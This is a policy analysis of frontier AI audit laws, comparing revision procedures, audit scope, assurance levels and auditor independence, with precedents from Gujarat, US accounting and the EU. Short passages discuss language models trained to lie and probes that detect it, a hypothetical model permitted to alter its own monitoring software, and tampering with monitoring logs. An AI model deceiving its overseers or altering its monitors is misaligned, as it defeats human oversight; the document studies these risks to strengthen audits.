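- An event-triggered review starts when something specified happens, such as a serious incident, a saturated test or a formal warning from the adviser.

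The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the first two. Its July text allows 180 days for the first rules on safety frameworks but sets no deadline for revising them after each yearly review, so the table uses an assumed 180 days for a revision, including public consultation. US procedure normally adds at least 30 days before a rule takes effect. The last two rows use an invented three-year sunset and 30-day deadline for an interim rule. The growth figures are based on the assumption that time horizons double every four months.

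| Route | Steps after the warning | Total | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking that starts at once | 180 days to write the rule, 30 before it applies | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| Annual review that has just finished | 365 days until the next review, then the same 210 | 575 days | 26 times |
| Three-year sunset that has just restarted | Wait for the next renewal vote | 3 years | About 500 times |
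| Event-triggered interim rule | 30 days to decide, immediate effect | 30 days | 1.2 times |

Even the 210-day route is slow by the industry's standards. On the day Burnham published the letter, Anthropic said it would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make the model safer. If a pause of that length began at the same time as the 210-day process, it would end more than five months before the new rule applied. 210 days is also an optimistic estimate, because an Under Secretary who sees no need for a new rule can take as long as they like.

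The FRONTIER Act allows a quick response to events at a single company. If an IVO decides that its earlier favourable finding about a developer no longer holds, it has seven days to report this, and the developer then has 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response. Officials would know the developer's plans within 28 days. But the rules for other developers would stay the same, even if all of them relied on the same faulty safeguard.

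Interim rules triggered by a serious event would fill this gap. The regulator could tighten a requirement for the whole industry within 30 days and consult afterwards. The interim rule would expire after 210 days unless a permanent one had replaced it. The adviser should be able to trigger the process, because a regulator that wanted to avoid the work could otherwise deny that anything serious had happened. Annual reviews are still necessary because an event may not be noticed until it is well under way, as the institute warned about self-improving AI.

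A sunset clause is a poor way to keep an entire AI law current. The law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a busy or divided legislature may let a useful law die. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and stayed lapsed for about six weeks. Sunsets are better suited to particular numbers and tests, which go out of date quickly, than to the duties to publish a plan or report an incident.

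Someone should also review whether the law as a whole works. Under the July text, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year, but only on the market for IVOs and their independence. Extending that report to cover whether the act reduces catastrophic risk would improve the law at little expense.

### When easy revision makes weakening easy

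The same procedures can weaken a law. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so an administration that dislikes regulation could choose someone who agrees. That person could use the first annual review to relax the framework rules, and the change could apply 210 days later. The rules must still cover every topic in the statute, but the statute doesn't specify how demanding they must be on each one. A court might strike down a poorly justified change, though probably not before developers had released models under the weaker rules.

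A sunset clause makes weakening easier still, because opponents of the law only have to block its renewal.

State law offers some protection. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged the Senate to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards. Such a minimum would leave California's and New York's duties in place even if the federal rule were weaker. But developers would have to follow several sets of rules, some of which may conflict.

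The procedure can also make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The regulator could tighten a requirement in 30 days through an interim rule. To loosen one, it would have to consult for the full 180 days, publish the adviser's opinion, and wait another 180 days before the change applied, which would give the legislature almost a year to object. The FRONTIER Act sets the same 180-day wait for raising its coverage thresholds. The legislature should also write a few minimum requirements into the statute, such as prompt incident reports, so that no regulator can remove them.

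Developers could fairly complain that a mistaken rule would then take a year to correct. If a badly designed test classed a harmless medical model as dangerous, patients might wait a year for it. Quick exemptions for individual models would solve most such cases, and interim rules would expire automatically. The remaining delays would still do harm, but a company can release a delayed model later, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied its weights.

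None of this stops a government from keeping the rules but weakening the body that applies them. A minister could halve the adviser's budget or leave its top posts empty without consulting anyone. To make that harder, the legislature could fix the adviser's budget for five years at a time, confirm its chair, and let the deputy take over automatically if a post stays vacant for more than 60 days.

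## What the audit examines

An advisory body can judge whether the rules are strict enough for the industry as a whole. Checking whether a particular developer follows them means reading its records, questioning its staff and testing its models. Audit laws give this work to outsiders, so whoever drafts the law has to decide what to ask the auditors to assess.

### Following a plan and having a good one

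Illinois requires only a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer followed its plan and the law. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit for every large frontier developer. Very large frontier developers would also need an adequacy assessment, which determines whether the plan is good enough.

A company can pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy assessment. Suppose its framework promises a review of the risks of internal use every six months, and managers hold and properly document reviews on 1 January and 1 July. On 10 January the company gives 500 engineers a new model that is allowed to change the software that monitors it. It releases the model in June after a full set of safety tests. A compliance auditor would find no breach, but an adequacy assessor should reject the framework because it left the company's riskiest use of the model unreviewed for almost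 six months.

A company can also break a promise without much effect on its test results, for example by making 9,000 test attacks after promising 10,000.

Compliance audits are still worth having. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. An outsider may also find breaches that the company has overlooked. The auditor has a written standard to work from, although a vague framework makes a poor standard.

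The Illinois audit covers more than the federal one would. The Illinois General Assembly text requires the auditor to check compliance with all of section 10, which includes transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to check incident reporting, which falls under a different section. The federal audit would cover only the framework, so a company that followed its framework could get a clean audit even if it had published a misleading transparency report.

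### Weighing benefits against an unknown risk

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an IVO that judges whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk must consider the probability and size of both. The natural way to do this is to multiply the harm, H, by its probability, p, and pass the model if the expected benefit, B, is greater than p × H.

If a model has benefits of $50 billion a year but might contribute to a catastrophe killing a million people, valuing each life at a round $10 million makes the harm $10 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 0.5%. A developer could therefore meet the test with an expected toll of almost 5,000 deaths a year.

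The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits doubled, so would the permitted risk. Nor does it require a company to take cheap precautions once the model has passed. If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, a $100 million safeguard that halved it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm each year. The company could still leave it out, although the risk rules of many other dangerous industries would require it.

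All of this assumes that the probability is known. If the evidence were consistent with anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, the expected harm would be between $1 billion and $200 billion a year, so the same model could pass easily or fail badly. The benefits are uncertain too. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, most of the $50 billion would exist without the new release, and the bill does not specify whether to count it. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have trials on thousands of patients, whereas no trial can measure how often a model contributes to mass deaths.

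An assessor can still apply the test at the extremes. A model that completes no weapons-related task should pass, and one that gives working instructions to anyone who asks should fail. For models in between, the assessor could calculate the break-even probability (1 in 200 in the example) and check whether the evidence rules out a higher one. If the evidence does not, the developer would have to add safeguards until it does.

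This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, but a pessimistic enough assessor could never rule out a 1 in 200 chance. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would therefore have to specify how to make the estimate, which the bill allows through regulations on minimum requirements for assessments. Without such rules, each IVO will probably rely on the benchmarks and methods in its own licence application, and two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

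### An audit from start to finish

An auditor starts by settling the scope: the period, the models and the promises to check. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by its best-known product. The company may also have preview versions for partners, custom versions for some customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public model. They recommend examining the company as a whole, including how it protects its weights, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the company's safeguards. The auditor should also set the tests and pass marks before seeing any results.

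Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a list of controls that an auditor can check. For example, to check the promise "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release", the auditor would look for a list of every release and, for each one, an earlier test record and the signature of the person who approved it. The evidence would come from organisation charts, internal reports, monitoring systems and code.

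Sharing this material is risky for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Both US texts therefore let a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and make them work on its premises. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it, which is difficult without notes. A secure room where the notes stay under the auditor's control would be a reasonable compromise.

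Interviews show whether the records match what happened. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, though they may also censor themselves. The auditor should speak to the engineer who ran a test as well as the manager who signed it off. The federal text expressly gives auditors access to personnel and systems. Illinois gives them access to "all materials reasonably necessary", and a company could argue that this does not include access to staff.

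The auditor then tests the models. This includes repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations, running new ones that the company has not seen, and switching off the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. The auditor also has to confirm that the model under test is the one that customers use. If a unique string of text is hidden in the test questions, a future model that can reproduce it was probably trained on those questions.

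After that, the auditor sends draft findings to the company, which can correct factual errors and add evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping a record of these exchanges so that readers can see what the company disputed. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors can.

Suppose the company made twelve releases and ran one of the biological tests three days after release. Both US texts require the auditor to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe "material deviations", but neither defines these terms. One auditor might therefore treat the late test as a paperwork problem because the model passed, while another would point out that the company went three days without knowing whether the model was dangerous. The second view is better, because the company promised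 to test before release so that it would know this before the public got access.

The final report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. This assessment is the part of a compliance audit closest to a judgment of quality.

Neither compliance clause sets a deadline for fixing what the auditor finds, but the adequacy assessment has a timetable. The developer has 14 days to describe its corrections, and the IVO has seven more to give an opinion on whether they are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the main findings. The July text sets no specific penalty for failing to make the corrections, although regulations could make some of them compulsory.

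Homewood and colleagues consider the stronger remedy of delaying certain development or deployment decisions until the company complies in key areas. A statute could limit this remedy to a short list of serious failures. The list should include a missing test for a dangerous ability, but not a late organisation chart.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that show how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

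| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface that returns its answers; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
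| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; computing records; internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, chips and buildings, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

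The difference between the levels is clearest when an auditor tries to find out whether a company has secretly trained another model. At level 1, the auditor has to trust the company's answer. At level 2, the auditor might find the model in a sample of records, but could easily miss it. A level 3 auditor would compare the work the company's chips did with the work the company declared, and a level 4 auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the chips or the logs.

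Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. One obstacle is ruling out hidden training runs. If a company's chips can perform 10^28 operations a year, a run at the legal threshold of 10^26 would use only 1% of that capacity. The auditor would therefore have to account for over 99% of the chips' work, which is technically hard to do reliably. Even perfect accounting would not reveal an employee carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

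Continuous monitoring is another obstacle, because developers change their systems often and nobody has agreed which changes matter. The third is the conflict between openness and security, since full access for auditors gives thieves more ways to break in. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out secure chips that let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

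The 2027 dates also assume that significant investment began soon after the paper was published. A legislature should not make level 3 compulsory on the basis of these dates.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither US text specifies a level, so an Illinois developer could probably meet its duty with an audit that relies heavily on its own statements. Large frontier developers could afford a level 2 requirement. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of the revenue of a company just above the state's $500 million threshold. At the very least, each report should state the audit's level, so that readers don't mistake a three-week check for a thorough investigation.

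### What access, data and computing power add

Developers resist giving auditors deep access, so it matters how much that access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three simulated audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each task, they trained a probe, a small neural network, to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, the number of examples it was given and how much of the audited model it had access to.

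At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and the one after that added the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its calculation.

| Task | Audited models | Examples | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | Data and computing power |
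| Detect an answer that really belongs to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24–72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average answers, and the auditor can see the answers without more access.

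The other two tasks use a score on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the answers could not beat 0.5 at detecting whether the developer had swapped them, however much data it had. Access to the numerical scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69.

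In the lie detection task, using the hidden layer closest to the output added an average of 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe using one hidden layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one using 3,000 examples and no hidden layers. Using one hidden layer and 3,000 examples raised the score to 0.98. The benefit varied between models, so an access rule that suits one developer's model may not suit another's.

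The probes scored much lower on new kinds of lie. The researchers had trained them on models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on others. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the probes for two models did about as well as guessing, and more access made the results slightly worse. More data often did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training examples.

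The experiments are only weak evidence about real audits. The small classifiers had five inputs each, and a result about them may not hold for a frontier model. The language models were much larger, but the researchers tested them on a set of lies with known answers, and a real auditor doesn't know in advance which replies are lies. The charts that compare the resources show the best of 64 attempts on the test data, which an auditor could not pick out without already knowing the answers. None of the tasks involved a dangerous capability, a company's records or an interview. Other methods might do better with the same resources.

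The results suggest that a law cannot guarantee a good audit by specifying access alone. Goyal and colleagues recommend setting access, data and computing power together for each audit task. A regulator should also not rely on a lie detector until someone has tested it on kinds of lie that are new to it.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit of a frontier developer can be out of date by the time it is published. Illinois requires a large developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the work. On a literal reading, a company could hire its auditor on 1 December 2028, receive the report in May 2029 and publish it at the end of that month. If the audit covered a model released in January 2028, the model would by then be seventeen months old. If time horizons had kept doubling every four months, they would have grown about nineteenfold since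 its release.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every twelve months, even in their most comprehensive version, but Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Both can be right because parts of a company change at different speeds. The rules about who can block a release may stay the same for a year, while engineers may adjust a safety filter every week.

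| Approach | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | The auditor checks who approved each release | A model can come and go between audits |
| Validity conditions | A favourable finding lapses if the model gains access to the web | Someone has to notice the change and report it |
| Event-triggered review | The auditor returns after a major release or serious incident | The company may dispute that the event was serious enough |
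| Continuous monitoring | Software alerts the auditor when engineers loosen a filter | The auditor needs lasting access to sensitive systems, and the software may fail |

Validity conditions are the easiest addition. An auditor would report that a company's safeguards work for a named version of the model, with the current filters and without web access, rather than simply that they work. Customers would then know when to stop relying on the finding. The Illinois text does not prevent auditors from writing their reports this way, and the state could encourage it before the first audits.

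The FRONTIER Act combines several approaches for very large developers. The IVO must report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change. The Act also sets a seven-day deadline for withdrawing a favourable finding, but this helps only if the IVO learns that something has changed. The developer must give the IVO information "upon request" but has no express duty to tell it about a new model or a weaker filter.

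The law should require developers to warn auditors before certain changes, such as a new model, a new tool or a looser safety filter. The list of changes should be short, because auditors would otherwise spend their time on minor updates, and the regulator should remove any type of change that proves harmless. The law could also make every conclusion about a particular model expire after three months unless the auditor renews it.

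### Who decides what the public reads

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Even the most comprehensive voluntary review that Homewood and colleagues suggest would give the public only a summary.

However, the developer writes the summary and makes the redactions, under the same rules that apply to its safety framework. The audit clause gives Illinois officials no right to the unredacted report, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or conceals a failure.

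The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem better for very large developers. The IVO sends its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot edit it before the government sees it. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction, but journalists and researchers cannot. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction is justified.

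The bill also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which Illinois does not list as a ground for redaction. Since the assessment is largely about those mechanisms, a company could try to redact most of the substance. The duty to publish covers regular reports but not urgent ones, so if an IVO withdrew a favourable finding in March, the public might see only the old report until the next regular one in June.

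When no law requires an audit, more of its terms are left to negotiation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened towards some evaluators.

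Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve the full text of reports but redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

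The companies fear that evaluators embedded with them will take their secrets to a rival. One proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That seems reasonable, because it protects secrets without affecting the findings. A second proposal would have company staff watch the evaluators work, which could make employees far less willing to speak openly in interviews.

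Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to, because they depend on the company for future access. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, changed the emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced their decisions. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

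A statute could settle much of this dispute by listing facts that a company may never redact: the scope of the audit, its assurance level, the overall conclusion, every serious breach, and any access the company refused. The auditor should send the full report directly to the regulator and publicly confirm that the company's summary is fair.

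## Who audits, who licenses the auditors and who pays

Even when a law lets an auditor publish bad news about a client, the auditor may have a good reason not to. In most audit systems the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI already rely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have selected. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

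### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether this pressure matters, and whether a regulator can remove it, comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

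Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited how long a firm could serve the same plant, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably selling reports without taking all the measurements.

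The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of them moved to a system with four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
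4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and didn't require finding more honest auditors.

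A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that average pollution at the plants in the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They stood to lose the most from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, a plant can still bribe them, and if the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

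### What carries over to a handful of clients

The conflict of interest is probably worse in AI than it was in Gujarat. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms filed 340 reports, or about eight each, so the average firm would have lost about 12% of that work if it had lost one plant. If ten AI developers each paid $1 million a year and four auditors shared the work equally, losing one developer would cost an auditor 40% of its income. The auditor might also lose access to models it needs for its own research.

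Central payment is easy to copy, since a regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment needs some adjustment, because an auditor with no biologists should not be assigned to a developer whose main danger is biological weapons. The regulator would have to choose at random from a shortlist of auditors with the right skills and no conflicts of interest.

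Because there are so few audits, it would be better to back-check part of every audit than to re-examine a random sample of developers. If the regulator re-examined a random 20% of developers each year, a dishonest auditor with one client would have about an even chance of going three years without a check. Suppose instead that a second team repeats part of each audit, and an auditor has falsified five of 50 reported test results. If the team repeats ten tests at random, it has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the false results. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available, because later changes to a filter could make an honest result look false.

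Paying auditors for accuracy works only where someone can measure the right answer. A second team can repeat a test of how often a model helps with weapons, but it cannot measure whether a safety framework is adequate, and two honest experts may disagree about that. A regulator could therefore reward accuracy on test results but should pay a flat fee for judgements such as whether a framework is adequate.

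Gujarat's reforms also do not address auditors' future employment. An evaluator whom the state assigns and pays may still hope to work for the laboratory under review, where salaries are much higher.

### Overseeing the auditors of company accounts

In US financial audit, Congress put an overseer above the auditors but left the client paying them. Before that overseer existed, the profession largely policed itself through reviews by other accounting firms. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work.

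The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and fines them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to independent members of its board, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

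The record since then is mixed. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the figures are still poor for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice, both of which AI auditors lack. However, these figures are known only because the board inspects audits.

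Auditors also should not know in advance which of their audits will be inspected. Senior staff at KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and used them to improve the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A regulator that rechecks a sample of AI audits should choose the sample after the auditor has filed its report.

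Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* draws a more optimistic lesson from Enron, arguing that audit firms stake their reputations on their work because a single fraud can destroy a firm, as it did Arthur Andersen. But this risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Its collapse also reduced the number of giant audit firms from five to four, which made it harder for a regulator to close another. Regulators would face the same difficulty from the start in a market with only three or four AI auditors.

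### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The closest precedent in technology is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses its auditor. An auditor may not have provided the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

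Most of the first reports came out in November 2024, and large accounting and consulting firms wrote many of them. Outside reviewers found that auditors often relied on the platform's own benchmarks for compliance, and that firms interpreted the same duty in different ways. The auditors were better at checking whether a platform had a complaints system than at judging whether it had reduced the risks to its users. Compliance audits and adequacy assessments differ in much the same way.

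The European Commission opened an investigation of X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, before the first audits were due, and fined the company €120 million two years later. An audit duty seems to work best alongside a regulator that can run its own investigations.

The EU's rules on auditor independence are stricter than most of those in the AI laws, but auditors still had no clear standard to apply. A frontier AI law that requires audits in 2028 will probably have the same weakness if there are no agreed tests by then.

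### The AI rules compared

The table compares the rules in Illinois and California with those in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Governor Newsom signed California's two measures into law on 9 September 2026.

| Law or bill | Audit required? | Official approval of auditors | Main independence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | None | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
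| California AB 1405 | No | Compulsory registration from 2029 | No interest likely to impair objectivity |
| California SB 813 | No | Voluntary designation as an IVO | IVO reports its funding sources each year |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, yearly | None | No financial interest, and no pay that depends on the result |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Yes, for very large developers | Licence | Independence from the AI industry |

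In every row, the developer chooses the auditor and pays it.

Illinois's bar on financial interests prevents the most obvious conflicts, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer. But an auditor that owns no shares in a developer may still be unable to risk a disagreement with it if all the auditor's income comes from that developer. A legal cap on income from any one developer, for example a quarter of the auditor's total, would address this more directly, though in such a small market most auditors would need other work to comply.

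California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules. According to Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

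California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward some of the preparation. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts on 1 January 2029. The ban covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. "State law" probably means California law, which does not require developers to have an audit, so the register may not apply to an audit of a San Francisco company under Illinois law.

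Designation as an IVO under SB 813 is optional and depends on expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers have some reason to hire a designated IVO, because the audit may help them in court. SB 813 also allows companies to reuse earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. This saves money, but the state will need to check that companies don't submit an old audit of office procedures when a dangerous model needs a new one.

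### Licences that an auditor can lose

The FRONTIER Act has the strongest sanction for a bad auditor. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO verified do not achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. The IVO keeps its licence if it reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and can show that the failure happened because the developer ignored the advice.

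This rule gives an IVO a good reason to report bad news, but also a reason to report everything. An assessor worried about its licence could list 200 possible weaknesses in each report, so that whichever one caused trouble would already be on record. The regulations should require the IVO to rank its findings and identify the few that should hold up a release.

The Under Secretary also needs a way to discover a failure before a disaster. The bill allows for extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which amounts to a power to order back-checks. But the bill does not require back-checks or expressly prevent the original IVO from checking its own work. Congress could copy the Gujarat design by requiring a different team to repeat a random sample of tests from every report.

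The Under Secretary may find it hard to revoke a licence if there are only a few IVOs. Suppose three IVOs each serve two very large developers, and one loses its licence. The other two would each have to take on another developer at short notice, without having seen its confidential information before. To avoid that disruption, the Under Secretary might overlook an IVO's failure. The regulations could require each IVO to keep its files ready for a successor, and let the Under Secretary suspend part of a licence, such as the right to assess biological risks.

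The bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materialises from a model that a licensed IVO assessed, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury that it caused by wilful misconduct. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the act and the Under Secretary's rules has a complete defence to such a claim. Section 5 prohibits knowingly misleading the government in a report but sets no fine for it, and the main sanction is losing the licence.

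There is a reasonable case for protecting IVOs from lawsuits. A body with $10 million in annual revenue could not pay damages for a disaster that killed thousands, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Without protection, the most careful people might stay out of the market. But protection would leave a careless IVO with little to fear from the people it harmed. It would be better to let victims sue for gross negligence, cap the damages at a multiple of the IVO's fees and require the IVO to carry insurance up to the cap. The insurer would then have a reason to check how the IVO works.

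### Whether there are enough auditors

No IVO exists yet under any of these laws. California has not published its criteria, Virginia's legislature has only ordered a study of licensing, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Nobody keeps a public count of qualified auditors. METR and Redwood Research have both investigated frontier developers, but they are small nonprofits that also have their own research to do.

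Illinois will probably require between five and twelve audits in 2028, because twelve developers have published safety policies and some may fall below the state's thresholds for compute or revenue. The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to add adequacy assessments that year. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. Very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, so unless officials finished early, the deadline would be about the end of 2028 or later. The Act's yearly compliance audits would begin by July 2028, but a developer's Illinois auditor could do much of that work during the Illinois audit.

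The next table shows roughly how many staff these audits would need. The estimate is based on ten large developers and five very large ones, Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, and the assumption that the whole fee pays for staff at $300,000 a year each.

| Work | Cost per developer | Total cost | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits of ten developers, limited assurance | $450,000 | $4.5 million | 15 |
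| Yearly audits of ten developers, moderate assurance | $1 million | $10 million | 33 |
| Continuous assessment of five very large developers | $3 million | $15 million | 50 |

These numbers are small compared with a large accounting firm, which employs more than 200,000 people. Its staff could check whether a manager signed a form before a release. California treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting rules, which should help accounting firms take on this work.

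People who can test the models are in short supply. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. METR's assessment of Anthropic took almost a year of one person's work to answer a single question. An audit that covers biology, cybersecurity and loss of control will need specialists in each.

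Strict independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse. The most obvious recruits are former employees of AI companies, and many still own shares that they can't easily sell because the companies are private. A law could let them help audit other companies, or place their shares in a trust. It should not let them audit a company whose shares they own, however short of staff the auditor is.

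A lack of auditors could also delay the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO, which starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to accept a client. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would cover capacity and barriers to entry in its yearly report on the IVO market, so Congress would learn of a shortage. But Congress would do better to pay for training now, since 50 specialists at $300,000 each cost $15 million a year.

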